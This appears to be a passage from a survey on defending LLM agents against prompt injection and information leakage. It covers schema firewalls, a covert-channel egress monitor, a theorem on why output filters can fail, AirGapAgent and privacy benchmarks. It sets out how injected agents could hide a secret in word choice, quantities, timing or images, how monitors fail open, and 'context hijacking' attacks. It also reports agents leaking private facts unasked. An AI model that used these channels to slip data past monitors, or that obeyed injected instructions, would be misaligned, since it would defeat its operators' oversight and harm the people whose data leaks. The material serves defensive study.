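The firewalls stopped most attacks on every model, and the judge rated the resulting plans slightly higher on average. GPT-5 was the only model that completed less of its plan with them. The rules also worked for people they weren't based on. The researchers derived the travel rules from conversations about two of the four users. With GPT-5, 6.4% of privacy attacks succeeded against those two and 9.1% against the others.

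Reducing detail worked much better than passing or blocking each item whole. On the travel attacks against two users, 67.3% of privacy attacks succeeded against a pass-or-block filter, compared with 5.5% against the firewalls. The difference in percentage points was largest for data unrelated to the trip. Both defenses did worst on facts that the travel agent needed in some form, where 76.2% of attacks succeeded against the filter and 23.8% against the firewalls.

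Abdelnabi and colleagues examined every attack that still succeeded. Most of the privacy failures disclosed more detail than necessary, such as naming rock climbing and scuba diving where "high-risk adventure activities" would have been enough. In others, a rule permitted a field such as recent insurance claims, but that field contained free text, which included details of equipment and amounts. They found no case in which manipulation had defeated the schema check.

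About three-quarters of the remaining action failures were attempts to steer the user's choice, mainly towards insurance the user didn't need. The offers used valid fields and contained no sales talk, so they passed the firewall. The 2025 design had a third firewall, a model that compared the assistant's decisions with rules about the user's preferences. It reduced such sales but didn't eliminate them, and the revised design leaves the choice to the assistant.

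These results probably make the firewalls look somewhat better than they are. ConVerse's developers wrote the attacks to test undefended assistants, and an attacker who knew the schema could concentrate on its permitted fields. Das and Fioretto (2026), who propose a competing method in *NeuroFilter*, argue that defences built on language models, including the 2025 firewalls, are slow and expensive. They also consider such defences weak against attackers who spread a request over several harmless-looking questions. Their paper appeared before the revised design, whose schema check doesn't have to recognise an attack. However, each of the two firewalls still calls a language model once per turn, so the delay and expense remain.

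### A valve order in three fields

The firewalls leave outgoing messages as free text, but a company could apply the same kind of schema to what its purchasing agent sends. Without a schema, the agent might send a supplier this email: "We would like 2,000 V-40 valves by 12 March. Our second production line restarts on the 16th, so if you can't deliver them all, 1,200 by the 12th and the rest in April would do. Would you lower the price if we took 2,400?"

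| In the email | In the fixed message |
|---|---|
| V-40 valves | Item: V-40, from a list of approved parts |
| 2,000 | Quantity: 2,000, a whole number from 1 to 2,500 |
| By 12 March | Delivery date: 12 March, within the next 180 days |
| The production line restarts on the 16th | No field |
| 1,200 first and the rest in April | No field |
| A lower price for 2,400 | No field |

Losing the explanation partly helps the company, because a supplier who knows when the line restarts also knows how badly the company needs the valves. Losing the exception does more harm, because a supplier with 1,200 valves in stock might decline an order that the company would gladly have split.

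The company could add fields for a second delivery, an offered price and a counter-offer, so some of the bargaining could still happen through numbers. But somebody has to foresee each kind of exception, and the supplier's system has to support the new fields. A message type meaning "an employee will contact you" would cover the cases nobody foresaw, but an employee would have to spend time on them.

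A schema can also cover the order of messages. *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026) proposes contracts between agents that specify who may send what next and when an exchange must stop. For a meeting, the contract would set how many people must accept and who may postpone. A contract for the valves could allow three counter-offers and forbid any further order once the first is confirmed, which would prevent some duplicate orders.

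The format check doesn't detect incorrect values that are permitted. If V-40 is the part number for a box of ten, an agent that orders 2,000 of them has ordered 20,000 valves, and every field is valid. The check also doesn't detect what a correct value reveals. A supplier who knows that each of the company's machines uses eight valves can infer from an order for 2,000 valves that the company plans to build about 250 machines. An agent under prompt injection could also order 2,045 valves to signal the $45 ceiling. Accepting only multiples of 100 would prevent that signal, but the agent could still send one through its choice of multiple.

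Abdelnabi and colleagues describe a related problem with the user's records. Their firewall makes each fact less specific separately, but the facts together may make a family easy to identify, such as one from the Paris area with two children, a strawberry allergy and a wheelchair.

### Tasks that don't fit a form

Fixed messages restore default-deny release for tasks that someone can list in advance. The alternative is to list the secrets, which fails open when the list is incomplete. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes such a failure in another defence, FlowSeal, which released a user's health detail in a ConVerse conversation because nobody had registered it as sensitive. A schema without a health field would have blocked the detail even though nobody had registered it.

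One objection to fixed messages is that people use agents for tasks they can't list in advance. A company that could reduce its purchasing to three fields would hardly need a language model to fill them in. Abdelnabi and colleagues partly accept this. They expect their converter to work best in subjects such as travel and insurance, where most of the vocabulary is known, and less well for writing software or open-ended collaboration, where more fields would have to hold free text.

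I think the objection is too strong as it stands, 

because a fixed message restricts what the agents say to each other and not how they reach a decision. The travel assistant still had to weigh hotels against a budget and change its plan when something was unavailable, and it did this about as well with the converter as without it.

Many of an agent's outgoing actions, such as placing an order or making a payment, are already structured tool calls, so the company can check their named fields without asking anyone to give up free conversation. But many of these calls also have a field that can hold any text, such as a description, comment or note.

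*ToolPrivacyBench* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured which private facts agents put in their tool calls. It gave nine agents 2,150 tasks in areas such as healthcare, finance and recruiting, using simulated business systems that recorded every call. For each task, a table listed the private facts each tool needed. For example, a patient's symptom belongs in the clinical record but not in a note attached to the payment. There was no attacker, and the users' requests were ordinary.

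On the 1,150 tasks written to involve private data, the agents scored between 92 and 98 out of 100 for task completion, but they disclosed far more information than the tools needed. About 51% of the private facts that did not belong in support tickets ended up in them. For messages handing work to another team, the figure was about 35%. These leaks repeatedly came through free-text fields. The extra details were meant to be helpful and the calls were valid, so a check of names and types would have passed them.

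The valve order has the same weakness if the supplier's form includes a box for notes. The agent could order 2,000 valves in the proper fields and paste the whole email, or just the price ceiling, into the box. *Causality Laundering* (2026) proposes automatic limits for such fields. A text field with a name like "note" or "description" may hold at most 100 characters and must not contain anything that looks like a password, and an optional text field may hold at most 50. These limits would stop the agent from pasting in a long document but not from revealing the ceiling, because "Our ceiling is $45 a valve." is only 27 characters long.

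Another approach is to have software shorten the text. *Indirect Prompt Injections* describes a "minimizer" that reduces what an agent sends to a tool and a "sanitizer" for what the tool returns. With both in place, attacks either never succeeded or had the lowest success rate on four benchmarks. But those benchmarks mainly test whether an outsider can divert the agent, and a minimizer that selects the words the supplier needs faces the same difficulty as any other content filter.

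The company could replace free text in the notes box with perhaps 20 standard phrases, about things such as the delivery gate and the packaging, and send anything else to an employee. That would work for most orders. It would do little for the agent's mail tool. Calls to that tool are also structured, so a format check can ensure that the letter goes to the supplier, but everything the company is worried about is in the body.

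## Information hidden in ordinary text: a monitor that measures it

An employee who reads the purchasing agent's letters before they go out would probably stop one that mentions the mid-forties. But the agent could also reveal the ceiling without mentioning it. If a prompt injection has told the agent which of several equally polite wordings goes with which price, the supplier can read the price from the wording. The letter would be accurate and on topic, so a search for confidential words would find nothing, and a careful reader would have no reason to stop it.

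### The confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers programs that people run on shared computers. A customer gives private data to a program that belongs to someone else and wants the result without the data reaching the program's owner. The confinement problem is how to run any such program so that it can't leak the data. Unlike a wrong result, a leak usually leaves the customer with no evidence.

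Some of the routes on Lampson's list are obvious, such as saving the data in a file that the owner can open later. The bill is harder to deal with because the owner has to receive a copy, and the program can encode information in it. Lampson thought that a restricted format could reduce this leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but that eliminating it would be much harder. Even without a bill, the program can leak information by varying how heavily it uses the computer, because another program running at the same time can detect the change in speed.

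Lampson used "covert channel" only for paths that nobody intended to carry information, such as the computer's speed, and called the bill a legitimate channel. The US Defense Department later adopted a broader meaning. *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, part of the department's criteria for secure computers, applies the term to any channel that a program can exploit to transfer information against the security policy. The wording of a letter is a covert channel in this broader sense when it hides a price.

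A sender who can choose among *n* equally acceptable versions of a letter can hide log₂(*n*) bits in that choice. Two versions allow one bit, and sixteen allow four.

Lampson's full remedy is to let the customer determine everything the program puts into the channel. For the bill, the customer would calculate the amount from published prices, and the program's owner could only accept or refuse the job. A less demanding alternative is to accept some leakage and limit the channel's capacity, as fixed message formats do. The valve order allowed 2,500 quantities and 180 delivery dates, so an agent free to choose both could hide up to log₂(2,500 × 180) ≈ 19 bits in one order, close to Lampson's estimate for the bill.

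Hidden channels are worth studying only where something already controls the open ones. Gligor (1993), in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, makes this point about computers on which users decide who may read their files. A hostile program acting for a user can release that user's files by ordinary means, so there is little point in asking how it might do so secretly. Likewise, a purchasing agent whose letters nobody checks can simply write that the ceiling is $45.

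### One point for outgoing text

*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) describes a monitor for agents that already have filters on destinations and recognisable secrets. Metere assumes that the attacker controls what the agent tries to send and when, and knows how the monitor works, but hasn't broken into the computer that runs it.

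All outgoing text passes through one point in the software around the agent, where the monitor runs a series of stages in a fixed order. A stage can pass the text, rewrite it, delay it or cancel it, and no later stage can reverse a cancellation. If a stage set to enforce its rule crashes, the monitor cancels the message. Metere had to build this in because the surrounding software ignores crashes in its add-ons, so a stage that crashed to block a message would otherwise have let it through.

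| Stage, in order | What it does |
|---|---|
| Canonicalizer | Removes invisible characters, replaces look-alike letters and puts named fields in a standard order |
| Taint tracker | Blocks passwords and values that carry a sensitivity label |
| Entropy scanner | Estimates how many hidden bits the text could carry |
| Replay sentinel | Flags a message that repeats an earlier one with cosmetic changes |
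| Noise injector | Standardises spacing and repeated punctuation |
| Semantic scrambler, or a language model in its place | Standardises the wording, or rephrases the whole message |
| Timing and volume controls | Delay messages, release them at a steady rate and limit their number |

The canonicalizer runs first so that the other stages receive clean text. The stages that measure or detect run before those that change the wording, so they assess what the agent originally wrote. The monitor can also send filler messages to hide when the agent is active, but this feature is off by default.

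The monitor keeps a budget of hidden bits for each destination. The budget refills at a set rate, and each suspicious message uses up some of it. When it runs out, the monitor delays or cancels further suspicious messages. The monitor deliberately overestimates how many bits a message hides. For example, base64 is a common way of writing binary data as letters and digits, and it carries at most 6 bits per character. The monitor would therefore count a block of 43 characters as up to 258 bits, whether it was a stolen key or a harmless attachment.

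The budget depends on the scanner detecting that a message might carry hidden information. The scanner looks for text that resembles random data, which a letter in ordinary sentences doesn't. However the agent chose its words, the letter would probably use little or none of the budget, so the protection against meanings hidden in the wording comes from the stages that rewrite it. Each destination also has its own budget, so a supplier who could receive mail at five permitted addresses would have five budgets.

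### Residual capacity

Most tests of agent filters count how many attacks succeed. Metere argues that this doesn't show how much information gets out, and he measures the residual capacity instead. For each hiding place, he wrote an encoder, which puts random bits into a harmless message, and a decoder, which tries to recover them from whatever the monitor lets through. If *X* is the bit that went in and *Y* is the bit that the decoder reports, the residual capacity is their mutual information:

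I(*X*;*Y*) = Σ p(*x*,*y*) log₂ [ p(*x*,*y*) / (p(*x*) p(*y*)) ]

The sum runs over the four combinations of *x* and *y*, and p is how often each occurs. A decoder that is always right receives one bit for each bit sent, while one that guesses receives nothing, even though it is right half the time. A decoder that is right three times out of four, with errors equally likely in both directions, receives about 0.19 bits for each bit sent.

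Guesses can match the hidden bits by luck in a small sample, which makes a closed channel appear slightly open. Metere therefore applies a standard correction. For *N* observations of two possible inputs and two possible outputs, he subtracts 1/(2*N* ln 2) from the estimate, about 0.0007 bits when *N* is 1,000, and counts any negative result as zero.

The result describes one encoder and one decoder. In information theory, capacity is the most that any use of the channel could convey (Moskowitz and Kang, 1994, *Covert Channels*). A measured zero therefore shows that a particular attack failed, but a better encoder might still get information through. Metere's method makes a claim of zero capacity easy to challenge, because anyone can add an encoder and rerun the test.

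### Results with fifteen encoders

Metere tested nine encoders that hide data in text, one that hides it in message timing, three that hide it in images and two that hide it in sound. He ran the text encoders with two settings. In the default setting, only the canonicalizer and taint tracker change or block anything, while the other stages record what they would have done. In the stricter setting, every stage acts. The table shows how much of each channel's capacity the monitor removed.

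| Where the data is hidden | Default | Every stage acting |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters, look-alike letters or the order of fields (five encoders) | 100% | 100% |
| Spacing or punctuation (two encoders) | 0% | 100% |
| Choice of synonyms | 0% | 100% |
| Blocks of encoded data | 0% | 100% |
| Time between messages | Not reported | 100% |

Metere reports an average of 60.2% across eleven channels for the default setting. He gives separate default results for only nine of them, and those average 55.6%. He also lists message length as a hiding place but reports no separate result for it.

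The stricter setting isn't the default because its stages could damage or block the tables, computer code and attachments in ordinary messages. Metere recommends that operators check what these stages would do to their own traffic before turning them on. In the default setting, the monitor flagged every message with hidden data, including those it let through. But Metere doesn't report how many harmless messages it flagged, and a stage triggered by ordinary variation in wording might flag a large share of them too.

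Rounding the sending times to a grid left about a fifth of the timing channel open. The only method that closed it was releasing messages at a constant rate, which delays them. The delay would hardly matter for a purchasing agent that writes ten letters a day, but it would be irritating in a live conversation.

The perfect scores are less impressive than they look because Metere, whose company Enclawed built the monitor, also built the tests, so the encoders represent attacks that the monitor's designer had in mind. Each text result comes from only 20 trials. In a separate test with 40 trials per channel, the semantic scrambler also reduced four encodings based on vocabulary and grammar to the level of guessing. The scrambler follows fixed rules, such as replacing every word in a group of synonyms with the same one, so it can't affect choices that its rules don't cover. Metere says that no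 finite set of rules covers every idiosyncrasy of phrasing. An encoder from an independent team would be a more demanding test.

### A language model as the last rewriter

The language model that can replace the semantic scrambler removes more variation than any other stage. It follows a fixed instruction to rephrase the outgoing message, which should remove the agent's own choice of words and sentence structure. Metere left this stage out of the measurements because it needs a live model and gives different results each time. He argues that it must be stronger than the fixed rules because it regenerates the whole text. That is plausible, but a model asked to rephrase a clear sentence may well keep most of it, and there are no measurements of how much hidden information survives.

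Using a language model here also means that the trusted code is no longer small, and the message the model rephrases may contain instructions addressed to it. Metere gives the model a fixed instruction to treat the message purely as data, but he accepts that a capable prompt injection could still get past this. The rewriter seems to receive only the outgoing message, so an injection couldn't make it reveal a secret that the agent hadn't already put there in some form. But it could make the rewriter leave the suspicious wording unchanged or alter a price.

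When the model is unavailable, the monitor sends the text on without rephrasing it, so this stage fails open, although the monitor cancels a message when other enforcing stages crash. Metere says an installation should run either the model or the fixed rules, not both, so nothing else would standardise the agent's vocabulary during an outage. As with GitLab's original sandbox, an attacker can disable the protection, here by overloading the rewriting service.

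Metere presumably chose this behaviour because outages are common and operators dislike losing messages. The company could instead hold the purchasing agent's letters until the model was available again, or fall back on the fixed rules. Either would be easy to justify for an agent whose letters can wait an hour.

Even a perfect rewriter would remove only information hidden in how a message is written. It is supposed to preserve the meaning, so a letter that says the manager won't go beyond the mid-forties would still reveal that limit after rewriting. The agent could also signal through what it chooses to say, for example by asking about packaging in some letters and delivery in others. A rewriter couldn't remove those questions without changing the letter's substance.

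### Signatures for images and sound

Images and recordings can hide far more data than a letter, and software can't reliably tell an innocent file from one that carries a message. Metere's monitor therefore treats an image or recording as suspect unless it has a digital signature from an approved source, such as the company's own chart software. The operator fixes the approved keys and file types when the system starts. If the signature is valid for that exact file, the monitor passes the file unchanged.

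The monitor alters any media file that an approved source hasn't signed. It removes sounds that are outside the range of human hearing or too faint to notice, and it reduces the number of colour levels in images. If the operator hasn't set up any approved sources, it alters every file. This is a mild form of denial by default, because unsigned files still go out after they are altered. The operator also has to build a single exit for media files, which the text monitor doesn't provide.

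A signature shows which program made a file but not what the file contains. An attacker who takes control of the running chart software can make it sign charts that contain hidden data until someone restarts it. At the default colour setting, the alterations remove data hidden in the finest gradations, but Metere acknowledges that data in coarser ones would survive. He leaves operators to decide whether to accept a visible loss of quality for more protection.

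One of the fifteen encoders still worked. It used the average brightness of each image in a series. Giving every image the same brightness would stop it but would spoil many of the images. The monitor instead rounds the brightness to one of eight levels, so each image can carry at most log₂(8) = 3 bits this way. At that rate, 86 images could carry a 256-bit key. Even two levels would leave one bit per image, which is all the encoder needed. Metere reports the rounding as a limit on the channel and doesn't claim to have closed it.

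### How long it takes to leak a key

Suppose the purchasing agent can read a file containing a 256-bit key, the number that unlocks the company's encrypted backups. For each letter it sends, it has sixteen equally acceptable phrasings, and no filter changes its choice. Each choice can encode log₂(16) = 4 bits, so leaking the key takes 256 ÷ 4 = 64 letters. With only two phrasings, each choice encodes one bit, and leaking the key takes 256 letters. At ten letters a day, the leak takes 6.4 days with sixteen phrasings and 25.6 days with two. The faster leak averages 256 ÷ (6.4 × 86,400) ≈ 0.0005 bits a second.

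The US government published figures for comparison in the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, usually called the Orange Book. Gligor says it first came out in 1983 and became a Defense Department standard in December 1985. The right-hand column shows how long the 256-bit key would take to send at each rate.

| Rate of leakage | Meaning in the Orange Book | Time to leak the key |
|---|---|---|
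| 100 bits a second | Anything faster is "high" | 2.6 seconds |
| 1 bit a second | Anything slower is acceptable in most settings | 4.3 minutes |
| 0.1 bits a second | The system should be able to record the use of anything faster | 43 minutes |
| 0.0005 bits a second | None (the agent's letters) | 6.4 days |

The reasons for these thresholds were practical. According to *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, many computer terminals of the time ran at about 100 bits a second, and it seemed wrong to call a computer secure if it could leak data as fast as a common terminal could display it. Slower channels were often built deep into a system's design, and closing them could make the computer much slower for legitimate users, so the threshold of one bit a second was a compromise between security and performance.

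The agent's letters would pass easily, because they leak more than 2,000 times more slowly than the acceptable limit and about 200 times more slowly than the level at which the system should keep records. Whether that is slow enough depends on the size of the secret. At 40 bits a day, a one-megabyte customer file, which has 8 million bits, would take about 550 years to leak, but the key would leak in a week. The price ceiling would take only two letters, since with 32 possible ceilings, as in the catalogue example, it is 5 bits long.

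Moskowitz and Kang, at the US Naval Research Laboratory, showed that a channel with zero capacity can still leak a short message. In their example, the first bit takes one unit of time to send, the second two, the third four, and so on. The average rate after *n* bits is *n*/(2ⁿ − 1), which falls towards zero, so the channel's capacity is zero. Yet it can carry a four-bit message without error in 15 units of time. They proposed a "small message criterion" that accounts for the secret's length and how accurately it arrives, as well as capacity. *A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement* similarly separates systems that a small, fixed leak would compromise from those that only a continuous, high-rate leak would.

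A budget like Metere's, which refills over time, suits the second kind of system. It can prevent an agent from quickly sending out a database, but a patient attacker can wait for it to refill. For a short secret, the company would need to limit the total number of hidden bits over the secret's useful life. It can shorten a key's useful life by changing the key. If it did so every day, the attacker would have at most 40 of the 256 bits before the key became useless, leaving far too many possibilities to search. The company can't change the most it can afford to pay for a valve in the same way. The total limit for that figure would have to be below 5 bits, and even one bit would halve the supplier's range of guesses.

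### A theorem about output filters

A company might hope that a sufficiently clever filter could recognise hidden messages and make budgets unnecessary. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that no efficient filter can do this for every possible model. Their theorem about output filters has three main assumptions:

- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that someone can create quickly but that take a very long time to solve, even with many computers. In the version they use, the solver must square a number again and again, keeping only the remainder after division by a large number *n* each time. The creator knows the two prime factors of *n* and can use them to skip to the answer.
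- The model has a lot of freedom in what it writes. A model that always gave the same answer would have nowhere to hide anything.
- Some standard determines how harmful each text is, but neither the model nor the filter can consult it. The standard represents the text's eventual effect on the world.

For any harmless model that meets these conditions, there is a second model whose texts are harmful by some standard, yet no efficient filter can tell those texts from the first model's. A filter is efficient if its running time doesn't grow explosively as the puzzle gets larger. Such a filter can fail even if it uses more computing power than the model.

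The proof relies on language models normally picking their words partly at random. In the second model, an encrypted message determines those picks instead. A well-encrypted message looks random, so the resulting text looks like ordinary output. The proof then defines harm so that whether the text is harmful depends on what one finds after recovering the message and solving the puzzle.

The theorem shows that such a model can exist, but not that existing agents behave this way. Ball and colleagues concede that some of the models in their proofs are contrived, but reply that security flaws have often looked contrived until someone used them. They mention a 2016 attack that took more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum network. The comparison supports caution with agents that may be hostile. It has little bearing on the leaks that companies meet most often, such as an agent copying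 the ceiling into a notes box to be helpful. A filter may well recognise that text because it is not encrypted.

The proof's test for harm also assumes unusual computing power. In the main version, the test has to solve a puzzle that would take any real recipient an impractical amount of time, so a supplier couldn't read the message either. If the puzzle were easier, the recipient could read the message, but so could a filter given the same computing time. Another of Ball and colleagues' results, on incoming prompts, is closer to the case of a leak to an accomplice. If the sender and the model share a secret key, no efficient filter can distinguish the sender's hidden instructions from innocent prompts. Metere cites similar constructions for hiding data in text and concludes that detection alone is a losing strategy.

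The theorem covers output filters that accept or reject a text, but not filters that rewrite it and so replace the choices in which the message was hidden. Ball and colleagues have a result about filters that edit prompts, but it applies only to edits that a hidden mark could survive. How much an editing filter can achieve therefore depends on how much of the text it may change.

Ball and colleagues' conclusion that safety can't come from filters outside the model is too broad for a company that can restrict what its agent sends as well as inspect it. The theorem needs a model with plenty of freedom in what it writes. The valve order's 19 bits are far too few for an encrypted puzzle, but they are enough for the price ceiling, which needs only five.

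## Boundaries without fixed domains: AirGapAgent and Persona Guardrail

Every filter described so far requires someone to have decided what may go to whom. For a guard, the networks it connects determine most of this in advance, but what an agent may share, and with whom, often changes from one task to the next.

### One price, two recipients

The finance officer asks the purchasing agent what the valves might cost, and the supplier asks it to reply to an offer. The agent should tell the finance officer "We can go to $45 a valve," but telling the supplier could raise the price. The rule has to depend on the recipient, because blocking the figure everywhere would stop the agent from helping finance, and allowing it everywhere would leave it unprotected. This is manageable for a single number, since a provenance label could list the finance officer as a reader and leave out the supplier.

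A summary is harder to handle because it is new text that nobody has classified. If the agent condenses twenty emails about the valves into one page, and one of them is an internal email about the ceiling, CaMeL's labels would keep the whole page from the supplier, even if the supplier wrote the other nineteen.

The same rule can be too lenient. Suppose one email says that the company needs the valves by 12 March, another that only the V-40 fits its machines, and a third that the only other manufacturer of the V-40 has stopped making it. The supplier is allowed to know each of these facts, so the combined label permits sending all three. The supplier can then infer that the company has no alternative and little time.

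*Beyond Disclosure* (2026) describes a related problem, contextual migration, in which information that a system legitimately holds in one setting moves into another with different norms. The paper argues that systems should keep and enforce the constraints attached to information, not just retrieve whatever matches the subject of a request. An agent that searches a mailbox for "valves" is retrieving by subject alone.

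An agent's memory can spread the problem across tasks. *PiSAs* (2026) tested groups of agents that serve several users. Under the strictest privacy instructions, a partly shared memory reduced inappropriate disclosures in the agents' messages from 9.9% to 6.4%. But information became visible where it shouldn't be more often, with the rate rising from 14.9–28.0% to 35.6–50.0%, because the violations had moved into the memory.

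### Contextual integrity

Researchers who study this problem in agents mostly start from contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 account of privacy. On this account, privacy depends on whether a flow of information suits its setting, rather than on the information alone. A doctor may properly pass a patient's test results to a specialist, but passing them to the patient's employer would violate the patient's privacy.

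*Privacy Conductor* (2026) lists five parameters that describe a flow, and all five must fit the norms of the setting. The table applies them to the price ceiling.

| Parameter | Message to finance | Message to the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The purchasing agent | The purchasing agent |
| Recipient | The finance officer | The supplier |
| Subject | The company | The company |
| Type of information | Highest acceptable price | Highest acceptable price |
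| Terms of transfer | In confidence, for budgeting | None |

The terms of transfer are the conditions under which someone shares information, such as a promise not to forward it. The subject in Nissenbaum's theory is normally a person, so applying it to a company's bargaining position stretches the theory somewhat, but the parameters still distinguish the two messages.

A guard can be seen as a case where people fix nearly all of these parameters in advance. Its place in the network determines the sender and recipient, the message format determines the type of information, and an agreement between governments sets the terms. An agent filter may have to work out these parameters for each message.

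The theory explains what to ask about a flow, but it doesn't supply the norms. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) notes that laws don't always match the norms people live by, and that collecting individual users' preferences can miss the collective side of privacy. Earlier researchers translated privacy legislation into logical formulas that software can check, according to *Privacy Conductor*, but somebody still had to supply the norm. Everyone in the purchasing department knows not to tell a supplier the ceiling, but probably nobody has written that rule down.

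### AirGapAgent: choosing the data before the conversation

*AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to build contextual integrity into an agent. Its agents answered outsiders' questions on behalf of 20 invented users, each with a record of 26 facts such as age, allergies and social security number. The eight tasks included booking a restaurant table and arranging a job interview. The researchers used a language model, Gemini Ultra, to determine which facts suited each task, and inspected the results by hand.

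Six of the 26 facts, including religion and home address, were inappropriate for every task. No fact was appropriate for every task. Whether the other 20 were appropriate depended on what the user wanted done, so a fixed label would have worked for only six facts.

In the simplest design, one model has access to the whole record and decides whether to answer each question. Bagdasarian and colleagues attacked this design with "context hijacking," in which the outsider misrepresents the situation to make disclosure seem appropriate. In one example, the outsider asks for the user's age during a restaurant booking, claiming that aliens have invaded and that the age is needed to save the Earth. The agent's stated reasoning was that revealing an age was a small concession in the circumstances.

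The researchers consider this harder to prevent than an ordinary jailbreak, an attempt to talk a model out of its safety rules. A model can always refuse to explain bomb-making, but it may need to tell a doctor about a medical condition, so an attacker only has to convince the model that they are the doctor.

AirGapAgent divides the work between two models:

1. The user describes the task. A model called the minimizer considers each kind of fact in the record, decides whether the task justifies revealing it, and copies out the permitted facts.
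2. A second model talks to the outsider and sees only those facts.

If *t* is the task, *U* the full record and *M* the minimizer, the second model receives

*U*ₘᵢₙ = *M*(*t*, *U*)

The outsider's question doesn't appear in this formula, so its wording can't change the selection. A successful deception can extract at most *U*ₘᵢₙ. If the outsider has a good reason to ask for something else, the request goes to the user, who can approve it.

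This gives the agent something like a security domain that lasts for one task. The user's description sets the boundary before the outsider says anything, much as a network's classification exists before any message arrives. But a language model determines what belongs inside, and it may be wrong.

The table gives percentages for the easier of the researchers' two sets of questions, with the undivided agent's figure first in each pair.

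| Model | Private facts withheld, ordinary questions: single model / AirGapAgent | Private facts withheld under attack: single model / AirGapAgent | Appropriate facts shared, ordinary questions: single model / AirGapAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 94.4 / 97.2 | 45.2 / 96.7 | 98.9 / 88.7 |
| GPT-4 | 93.8 / 97.0 | 31.4 / 86.8 | 79.6 / 78.9 |
| Mistral Large | 88.9 / 95.7 | 34.8 / 90.9 | 87.1 / 83.2 |

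The separation clearly works against this attack, although with Gemini Ultra the agent also withheld about ten percentage points more of what it should have shared. These results come from multiple-choice questions, each asked in a single-turn conversation. When agents answered the full set of questions in their own words, AirGapAgent withheld 84.2% of private facts under attack. Gemini Ultra also had an advantage because it had written the labels that defined a correct answer. Some of those labels were odd, such as one that marked holiday preferences as suitable for a job interview on the grounds that an employer has to schedule shifts.

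A further test suggests that the task is a less reliable boundary when it is described vaguely. The researchers gave the minimizer only a broad area, such as health care, instead of the specific task. Even without an attack, the share of private facts withheld fell from 96.8% to 68.6%, and for film recommendations it fell from 95.7% to 50.0%. An employee who tells the purchasing agent to "deal with the supplier" would give the minimizer a similarly vague description.

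AirGapAgent would keep salary lists and bank details out of the purchasing agent's negotiation. It wouldn't protect the ceiling. The agent needs the ceiling to bargain, so even a perfect minimizer would include it. Like the travel assistant's firewalls, the design assumes that the user's records contain no hostile text.

### Tests of current models

The models in those tests are now old, and newer ones may judge such flows better. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCIScope*, tested 12 combinations of model and agent software on 936 office tasks in simulated versions of 11 applications, including Gmail, Slack and a calendar.

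For each task, a written contract listed the protected facts and the people who must not receive them. A language model drafted the contract and then judged each fact from three points of view, ranging from very cautious to relaxed about privacy. The researchers kept a fact as protected only if all three judgments supported protecting it. They also had a model check each contract against the text of a privacy law or regulation. The agents never saw the contracts.

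In one task, a recruiting coordinator wants an email telling an engineering manager where each job applicant stands. The recruiting files mention that one applicant disclosed a misdemeanour from 2017. The manager is allowed to know the applicant's experience and interview stage, but not the result of the background check. An agent running GPT-6 Astra included the misdemeanour in the email, although nobody had attacked the agent or asked for that information.

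| Model and agent software | Tasks with a leak, one run | Tasks with a leak in any of five runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 32.5% | 46.0% | 97.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenClaw | 36.9% | 48.1% | 95.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI Agents SDK | 45.0% | 54.1% | 96.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google ADK | 79.3% | 96.4% | 95.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google ADK | 94.4% | 98.2% | 99.0% |

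These rates are much higher than one should expect in ordinary use. Guo and colleagues rewrote the requests to encourage too much detail, for example by asking for the source's exact wording, and kept only tasks on which another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had leaked something. The differences between agents and between kinds of data are more informative. On average, agents leaked 17.1% of the protected credit-card details and 29.4% of the social security numbers, but 76.5% of the booking details and 84.7% of the personal preferences.

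The models seem to recognise data that looks secret in any context more reliably than data that is wrong for a particular recipient. If so, they would be more likely to miss the price ceiling, which looks like any other number. But part of the gap may come from disagreement about the norms. The person who checked a sample of the contracts thought hotel staff could reasonably learn some guests' preferences.

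Ebead, Formanek and Leibo (2026), in *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity*, found a similar weakness in simulated conversations, where models gave information to the rightful recipients when they needed it but also to people with no right to it. Training may reduce such leaks. *It Takes Two* (2026) followed a small model through 48 tasks, where a fact appropriate in one task could be inappropriate in another. The share of facts the model had leaked at least once reached about 26% before special training and stayed below 5% afterwards.

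All of this measures what models disclose while doing a job, which may differ from what they would say if asked to judge the disclosure. *IDP-Bench* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark, PrivacyLens, in which models often behaved differently in the two situations. Guo and colleagues also provide some evidence about judging, because they used GPT-5.4 to detect the leaks. In 92% of 50 tasks, it agreed with a human reviewer about whether a leak had occurred.

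That judge was given the contract. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) reports a similar result from CI-Bench, a 2024 benchmark in which models judged flows markedly better when the relevant norm was stated. Working out the norm is probably harder for a model than applying it.

*Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tests an output filter that isn't told enough about the task. A separate model removed unsuitable material from three agents' messages before sending. Leakage fell from 37.7% to 10.2% of scenarios, but the share of messages that contained everything the recipient needed also fell, from 63.3% to 22.5%.

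Instructions to the agents themselves worked better. Three versions reduced leakage to between 12.5% and 15.4% while making the messages more complete. The most useful version told the agent to name the recipient and the norms that applied to them before writing. Such an instruction helps a careless agent, but a prompt injection could override it. An independent filter would need to get the recipient and norms from a source the agent can't alter.

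### Persona Guardrail: describing what an agent is for

If an agent has a narrow job, the company running it may not need to judge every information flow. It can instead check whether each message belongs to that job. A ride-booking assistant has no reason to give medical advice to anyone. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that Uber runs on this principle for customer-facing agents. The filter checks each request before it reaches the agent and each response before it reaches the customer.

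The filter uses lists of permitted and prohibited kinds of message, written in ordinary language. The company makes them as follows:

1. A language model examines the agent's code, tools, instructions and product requirements, and drafts an allowlist of the requests the agent should handle.
2. The filter runs on live traffic without blocking anything, and the company adds legitimate requests that the draft missed.
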